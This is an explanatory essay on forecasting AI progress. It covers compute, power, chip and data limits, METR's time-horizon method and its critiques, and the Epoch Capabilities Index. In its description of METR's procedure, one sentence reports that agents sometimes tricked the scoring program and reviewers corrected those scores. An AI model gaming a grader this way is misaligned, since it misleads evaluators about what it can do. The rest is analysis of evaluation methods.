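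Compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than total training compute for long. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fivefold a year. Its share would be about 6% after four months and 34% after eight, and would reach 100% in the eleventh month. After that, it could grow no faster than the total, so a tenfold increase would take about 17 months instead of four. Even if each tenfold increase still brought the same improvement, progress would be about four times slower. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that the growth of reasoning training could slow within about a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow with it.

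*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, used this to predict when growth in abilities would slow. The length of tasks models could complete was then doubling about every 3.5 months, and the essay predicted a return to the older seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending. The faster growth would leave a lasting gain, since two years of it makes the tasks about ten times longer than they would have been at the old pace. The essay also noted that the prediction could fail if models became useful enough to speed up the companies' own research.

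The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the best score as rising in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September 2026, a rise of just under 15 points a year. METR's measure of task length is less useful because its tasks became too short for the best models during the year. The mathematics results described earlier, which mostly date from the second half of 2026, don't look like a slowdown either.

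It is harder to tell whether the argument was wrong or another input made up the difference. Companies do not publish what share of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot check whether the easy growth has ended, or when. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to Globaïa's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speedup to AI helping the researchers. That is close to how the essay said its prediction could fail, although the estimated speedup fell from 2 to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. The prediction also covers 2027, but so far its timing has been wrong. The arithmetic behind it still holds for any new input that starts small.

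The burst of growth is also hard to attribute to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, greater inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

### Electricity and grid connections

Growth could stall if AI runs out of power. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice as much as now and about 3% of world demand. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports the agency's finding that 93 large AI sites under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, comparable to Britain's peak demand. In several major markets, announced data centers would need more than the local power system's current peak demand. A data center takes two or three years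 to build, and a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long.

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projected that AI-focused data centers would use three times as much electricity by 2030. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much computing that would support. The company's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, so each unit of power supported about a third more computing every year. If that efficiency gain continues for five years and electricity use triples, the world's AI computing would grow about 13-fold, or 1.7 times a year, compared with a tripling in 2025. So either the growth of computing slows a great deal before 2030, AI uses far more electricity than the IEA expects, or efficiency improves faster than it has.

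People who doubt that a power shortage will stall growth usually argue that a company training a frontier model needs power at only a few sites. Epoch AI finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in about two years. The largest known one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the standard unit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. The argument is convincing for the next year or two, because much of the necessary construction is under way. It is weaker for 2029 and 2030, because power lines for those years would have to be in planning now.

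### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute has grown faster, at fivefold a year, partly because the leading companies have taken a larger share of the world's chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the supply.

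By the spring of 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, an early sign of scarcity. The IEA also found that supplies of advanced chips and other computer components had tightened. Memory matters especially for reasoning models, because a chip generating a long chain of thought has to keep fetching data about everything the model has written so far. A chip's usefulness therefore depends on more than how many calculations it can do. More encouragingly for developers, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

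### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output and most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies behind it. If the leading developers use up their headroom and still want fourfold growth, the whole industry has to grow that fast, and spending has to more than double every year even as computing gets cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $2 trillion in 2028, $4 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate economic growth.

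Financial forecasters expect slower growth. A Bank of America note from October, covered in EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026), projects that data center spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028, growing by a factor of about 1.45 a year. If chips deliver 49% more computing power per dollar each year, the computing power bought annually would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year, modestly below the present 2.5.

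The best argument against an early financial limit is that customers are willing to pay. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the company was spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, and that spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Revenue can't triple every quarter for long, but investment can continue as long as investors expect the next data center to pay for itself.

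Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, the growth would not stop immediately. They would keep adding chips at the same rate, with each generation better than the last, and their researchers could still train new models on the chips they already had.

### Training text and training problems

Epoch AI has estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good-quality text and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032, as Longterm Wiki reports. A rough calculation gives a date inside that range. Hoffmann and colleagues' work suggests a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, according to Epoch AI. If all of that had gone into text prediction, the rule would give about two trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. Because the amount of text grows with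 the square root of the compute, reaching 300 trillion tokens would take about 55 times more compute, or two and a half years of growth at fivefold per year. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, though the benefit shrinks with each repetition.

Reinforcement learning avoids this limit because the model writes its own training text. R1's training produced about two trillion tokens of text. But problems with checkable answers are also limited, and fewer remain useful as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues' recipe permanently drops problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that it might be hard to find, write or generate enough varied problems, and that nobody knew how well the training would carry over to subjects outside mathematics and code.

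Mathematics has turned out to have plenty of problems for training AI models. A proof checker can check an attempted proof of any formally stated theorem, including theorems nobody has proved, so a company can always find harder problems. In subjects without such a checker, people have to write the problems or grade the answers, so a shortage is much more likely. That shortage would hold back only some abilities, while limits on electricity or chips would affect all of them.

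### Diminishing returns to longer thinking

On many benchmarks, scores rise by about the same amount each time the length of the chain of thought is multiplied by a given factor, so each equal gain requires a larger increase in length. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, reinforcement learning added about 6 percentage points to one model's score without lengthening its answers. Another 28 points came from chains of thought up to 30 times as long. A second thirtyfold increase would make answers 900 times as long as the originals. Longer answers also raise the cost of every use of the model, whereas training is a one-time expense.

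The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the recent gains came mainly from models producing longer answers. *METR Time Horizons* infers that, if he is right, progress should soon slow to its pre-2024 pace. The move to longer answers would then be another, more expensive, temporary burst of progress.

Falling prices weaken this objection considerably. If the cost of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a thirtyfold increase in cost is offset in 18 to 25 months. Some answers are also worth a high price. OpenAI's October results in mathematics cost perhaps $100 to $1,000 each, which is far too much to spend on a homework problem but a low price for a theorem. Diminishing returns seem more likely to limit how widely people use the strongest settings than what those settings can do.

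### What would slow first, and how it would show

Training runs will probably stop getting longer before the other inputs reach their limits. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime, and that frontier models will reach this length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaces longer runs, fivefold growth in training compute becomes about 3.6-fold. The leading companies could become unable to increase their share of the world's chips near the end of the decade, at about the time when new power lines and trillion-dollar budgets become hardest to arrange. Algorithms are the hardest input to predict, because they have no measurable physical limit and AI systems increasingly help to find them.

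A slowdown caused by a shortage of power, chips or money should appear first in economic figures. Growth in chip sales and in AI companies' spending on computing would fall, and the abilities of new models would improve more slowly some months later, because developers need time to install the chips and train on them. If good training problems ran short instead, chip sales would keep growing while test scores rose more slowly, perhaps in only some subjects.

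If task length went back from doubling every 3.5 months to doubling every seven, the slope on a logarithmic chart would halve, but task length would still more than triple every year. If progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index returned to the pace of models without reasoning training, scores would rise 6 points a year instead of 14. After six months, the best model would be only 4 points below the 14-point trend, the same as the gap between the first- and third-ranked models in September 2026. Forecasters would probably need more than half a year of new models to distinguish such a slowdown from the normal unevenness of releases.

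## How does extrapolating from task length work?

A slowdown would be easier to detect on a scale with no maximum score. METR's time horizon comes close, because people can in principle always find a longer task. To extrapolate from it, forecasters assume that the length of task models can complete will keep doubling at its past rate, then calculate when it will reach a week, a month or a year. The reliability of that date depends on how METR turns measured task times into a trend line.

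### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, by rewriting parts of it for a GPU, takes eight hours. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. A program scores every task.

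METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while testing the task.

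METR then runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program and correct those scores. METR now has a human completion time for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures on it.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

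ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *p* is the model's chance of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. Each doubling of task length lowers it by β, the slope. The fit uses the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that one kind of puzzle can't dominate the result.

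The 50% horizon is the length at which the right side equals 0, which is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is

*h<sub>p</sub>* = *h*<sub>50</sub> / 2<sup>ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β</sup>

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 240 minutes divided by 2<sup>2.31</sup>, or about 48 minutes. The same curve gives the model's chances at other lengths:

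| Task length for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 12% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The curve falls slowly, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours still fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks and finishes some tasks that take a person a week. The formula puts the same model's 99% horizon at just over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

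When a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, it tends to succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's original estimate. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a given task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated runs were independent. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information, and the number of different tasks limits the precision of the estimate.

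### From the curve to a forecast

METR gives each model a point on a chart, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its horizon on the vertical one. It then fits a straight line through the models that were at the frontier when they came out:

log<sub>2</sub>(*h*) = *a* + *D*/*d*

*D* is the release date in months and *d* is the doubling time. If the horizon on the line is 4 hours in a given month and 32 hours nine months later, it has doubled three times, so *d* is three months. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line.

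Forecasters extend the trend line until it reaches a chosen task length, such as a working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizon each time. If dropping a few hard tasks changes the horizon a lot, the interval is wide. The intervals account only for chance in which tasks METR included.

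### Three rounds of measurement

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported results for 13 frontier models released since 2019. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months, though the researchers noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. They extended the trend to project that models would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

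In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and revised or removed some faulty ones. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and relied on estimates for the other 26. Selected results show how wide the intervals were:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
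|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

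For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, or about 4.3 months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. With the old tasks, it was 165 days for the same period. The two fits used mostly the same models, so changing the tasks was enough to shorten the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

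The choice of starting year made an even larger difference. METR's figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon would reach one month in the summer of 2028 at the first rate, the autumn of 2027 at the second and early 2027 at the third. Forecasters who believe that reasoning models started a new period of growth have reason to use only the recent data, but the slope is then less certain because it is based on fewer models.

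None of these tasks took a person more than 30 hours, which was too short for the best models by the spring of 2026.

METR published another update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer and some that call for judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

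That is about 110 days, just inside METR's January interval. The update is therefore weak evidence that growth sped up during 2026. It is stronger evidence against the return to a seven-month pace that the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted.

The update also allows a test of the original extrapolation. A horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about five hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's was closer to 40 hours, about eight times as long. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with January's doubling time of 131 days would have given about 27 hours, well within measurement error. The method was more accurate over ten months with a recent growth rate than over 18 months with a six-year average.

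If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in spring 2027. If it doubled every seven months instead, it would get there in late 2027, still a year before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues gave.

### Could the growth already be slowing?

Growth that keeps accelerating may be the first half of an S-curve. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data also fit a curve that slows down. If progress follows that curve, extending the exponential trend would greatly overestimate future task lengths.

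METR responds to proposals of this kind that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve is very little evidence of where its ceiling lies. Suppose one S-curve levels off at 1,000 hours, about six months of work, and another at 10,000 hours, about five years. When the horizon is 40 hours, the first curve is only 4% below a pure exponential and the second 0.4% below. Measurements that can be wrong by a factor of two are too imprecise to distinguish the two curves from each other or from an exponential with no ceiling. A fitted ceiling therefore depends mostly on noise in the last few points.

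If the growth of task length follows an S-curve, it had not passed the midpoint by the end of 2025. Past the midpoint, the horizon would gain fewer hours each month, but later models show it gaining more. It grew by about half an hour a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, then by about three and a half hours a month over the ten months from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.6 lies between those two models, at about 12 hours in February 2026. METR changed its tasks during this period, but that could hardly account for a sevenfold difference.

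By the same reasoning, supporters of the straight line cannot claim that an exponential's fit to past data rules out a ceiling at 1,000 hours. At the present rate, AI would reach that length in less than a year and a half. The supply of computing power and of training problems is better evidence about whether growth will slow.

### An hour does not always buy the same amount of difficulty

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They replaced log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) in the formula above with a flexible function of it, which is the same for all models. This function can rise steeply in one range and slowly in another. They fit its shape to the data, with the constraint that longer tasks never count as easier.

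The resulting function is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's set, tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI than those that take a few minutes. A jump in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same size on the chart.

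A more flexible curve always fits the data it was built on at least as well as a less flexible one, so the two statisticians tested theirs on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They divided 79 families of tasks into five groups, left out one group at a time, and predicted the models' success on it from the other four. Their approach did better than the standard curve on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

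This is a problem for doubling times fitted to data from 2023 or 2024 onward, because the earliest models in those fits, such as GPT-4, have horizons in the flat range. In that range, a small change in ability or in the choice of tasks changes the horizon a lot. The 57% cut to one GPT-4 estimate in January may be an example.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their method also gives each model an ability score that is not measured in time. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's published points, and closer to them than the corrected horizons are. So METR's line may be a good record of growing ability even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. Such errors matter little for judging whether progress is steady, but predicting when AI will manage tasks of a particular length requires an accurate conversion between ability and time.

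That conversion is least certain for long tasks, because the near-straight relation seen up to about 30 hours may not continue to 100 or 300 hours. If difficulty hardly rises between a week's work and a month's, the horizon could cross that range in a few weeks without any unusual improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could appear to stall while the models keep improving at their usual rate.

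In other subjects, task length may not predict difficulty at all. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, it found little relation between how long people took and whether AI succeeded, so a time horizon calculated from such data would mean little.

### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

Many of the method's uncertainties affect all models alike. If the human times are all half what they should be, every model's horizon will be too. On a logarithmic chart, this lowers the whole line by one doubling without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, the forecast date for any milestone would then be 3.6 months too late.

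The choice of curve affects the estimates by about as much. METR (2026) warned in March that the logistic curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For the model in the worked example, changes that large would reduce the 50% horizon from 4 hours to 2.6 and raise the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to 97. The 80% horizon is the less certain of the two, and it matters more to a company deciding which tasks to give an agent.

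The pseudonymous *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times that METR uses to measure task length. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it is based on one or two people's times or on a guess. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. People also differ widely in speed, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out the time people spent on failed attempts. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone underestimate the length of tasks that some professionals fail.

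The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the true figure is within 10% of 3.6 months, it is between about 3.2 and 4 months. Choosing a different starting year produces a much wider range.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Suppose the horizon appears to grow from 1 hour to 32 hours in 18 months, which is one doubling every 3.6 months. If the people who timed the long tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the short ones, an ordinary professional would need 64 hours, and the horizon would have doubled every three months. But if nobody timed the long tasks and experts guessed twice their real length, the horizon would have reached only 16 hours, doubling every four and a half months.

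Guessed task times are more common among long tasks, where they can do this damage. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all the tasks as lacking a valid measured time, but in *Time Horizon 1.1*, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (84%) lacked one. Timing people on more of the long tasks would improve the forecast more than better statistical methods would.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* provides a partial check by applying the method to a different set of tasks, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It finds that time horizons doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's estimates for those two models were 3.5 minutes and about 12 hours. The estimates differ by a factor of seven for GPT-4 and three for Opus 4.6, but both sets of tasks show rapid exponential growth. The doubling times also differ enough to affect forecasts. Time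 horizons would take about ten months to grow from 40 hours to a working month at the WeirdML rate, and about seven at METR's.

### When a long project is many short ones

Extrapolating from task length assumes that a month-long task differs from an hour-long one only in length. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts this. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game, about a day's work, could be split among several people, but the parts keep affecting one another, so one person will probably finish sooner. But on a month-long project, a team can write a design document, give the checkout page to one person and the inventory page to another, and finish faster than anyone working alone.

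Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", just as a school test with 100 questions is 100 very short tasks. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would divide up the work as managers, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records detailed enough that no agent needed to understand the whole project. Their time horizon would no longer have a meaningful upper limit, and the straight line on METR's chart would bend upward.

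By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Cotra estimates that such projects would take a person weeks or months, while the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours. The results were imperfect, and the projects had unusually exact specifications, so the agents could tell whether each piece worked.

Being able to detect failures matters a great deal. Suppose a 1,000-hour project divides into 25 pieces of 40 hours, and an agent succeeds at each piece half the time. If nobody can tell which pieces have failed, the chance that all 25 are right is about one in 34 million. If a test exposes every failure and attempts are independent, the agent needs about two attempts per piece, or 50 in all, to finish the project. Real failures tend to repeat, as the high share of unanimous runs shows, so some pieces would need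 a different approach and not just another attempt.

Cotra's scenario also requires consistent success, which models reach on tasks of a given length well after they reach 50% success. With a slope of 0.6, a model that succeeds at 90% of 80-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 1,000 hours. At the present growth rate, getting there from 40 hours would take about 17 months, until early 2028. If the slope is twice as steep, which is conceivable given METR's tests of other curves, a 50% horizon of about 285 hours would be enough, and reaching it would take ten months.

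Cotra thinks the extreme case probably won't quite come true. People on large projects benefit from a shared sense of the whole that written tickets don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months. But agents are cheap and can do far more planning and record-keeping than any human team would tolerate, so the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

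Cotra's tentative example of a task that really is a year long is a mathematician working on one hard conjecture for a year. AI systems have since settled many such conjectures, but it is hard to say how long each task is. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the length could be the years mathematicians had spent on it, the 88 hours OpenAI's agents took, or the time one expert would have needed if they had started with the right idea.

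One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring task length by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time a single person needs. A project that splits easily would then count as short, while one in which every step depends on the last would still count as long. METR's definition already partly does this. Under it, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of "serial human labor".

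Strict definitions make suitable test tasks scarcer as the horizon grows, and timing people on them gets expensive. Three successful attempts at a month-long task take about 500 hours of skilled work. Even if nobody failed, twenty such tasks would need 10,000 hours, four times the total human timing in the original study.

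## Can many tests be combined into one score and forecast from compute?

Benchmark scores are much cheaper to collect than timed human work, and developers already publish many of them. But no single benchmark gives a long trend. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and a new test may at first be too hard for any model. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both have scored zero on FrontierMath, although the second was much better than the first. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark shows progress only between those extremes, so measuring a longer trend requires combining several benchmarks.

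### Joining tests that share only some models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join them with a formula like those that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *s* is the model's expected score, *C* its ability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula can also be written in log-odds, as ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = α(*C* − *D*).

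Suppose that models P, Q and R take an easy test, and that Q, R and T take a hard one:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| T | not taken | 88% | 3 |

As with Celsius, we have to choose the scale's zero and unit. If we give the easy test difficulty 0 and slope 1, a model's ability equals its log odds on that test, which are 0, 1 and 2 for P, Q and R. On the hard test, the log odds are −2 for Q and 0 for R. One unit of ability adds 2 to the log odds there, so the slope is 2. R scores 50% on the hard test, so the test's difficulty equals R's ability, 2. T's log odds on the hard test are 2, which puts T one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3.

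P and T never took the same test, yet the method puts them three units apart. It also predicts that T would get 95% on the easy test and P about 2% on the hard one. If only one model had taken both tests, many combinations of slope and difficulty would fit the hard test equally well, and T's ability would remain unknown.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes matches real scores exactly, so the researchers chose values that made the squared errors small. As in METR's method, the fit does not use release dates. It also does not use training compute.

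The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. Someone watching only one of these tests would misjudge how fast the models were improving.

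In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI can now say that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A perfect score would still require infinite ability in the formula, so Epoch AI treats 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on that choice. The log odds are 6.9 at 99.9% and 4.6 at 99%, so the choice could matter for a model with several perfect scores.

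A single score also hides differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall in September, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 on software. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis that found a second pattern in benchmark scores, in which strong coding is combined with weak vision and mathematics. Its author called this "Claudiness", after the models that showed it.

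### What 0.55 units a year means

Among models that set a record on release, ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To make the number easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related ability to METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, the horizon is

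*h* = *e*<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>

A yearly gain of 0.55 in *C* multiplies the horizon by *e*<sup>3.69 × 0.55</sup>, or about 7.6. The horizon therefore doubles every 4.1 months, although the paper's main text says "around 5". The interval for the yearly gain implies 5.3-fold to 11.8-fold growth in the horizon. METR found a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's data.

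Later models provide a better check. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. GPT-5 scored 150 and had a horizon of about 3.6 hours. Astra's score was 169 by November, which implies 3.8 more doublings and a horizon of about 50 hours. Its September score of 166 implies 33 hours. METR measured Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, so the conversion worked well over a year of rapid growth.

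Ho and colleagues also extended their trend to October 2028, when it would reach about 4.4 units. They translated this into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks around the clock or almost a year of 40-hour weeks. The ability forecast is easier to interpret than its translation into weeks, and both assume that the causes of past growth continue unchanged.

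One shorter-term forecast can already be checked. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI projected that a record-setting model in mid-November would score about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 174, the top of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but that this result is "just one data point". The change of method between the forecast and the result had also moved scores by about a point on average.

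### Testing for acceleration on unseen data

Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test on four measures: its index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a score built from WeirdML. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve only to the earlier AI models, measured its error on later ones, then added the next model and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. A curve that fits noise in past data gets no advantage from this procedure, because the noise does not help it predict new models'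 scores.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions of the index, the time horizon and the mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but cannot show whether the pace changed once, in 2024, or growth keeps getting faster. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

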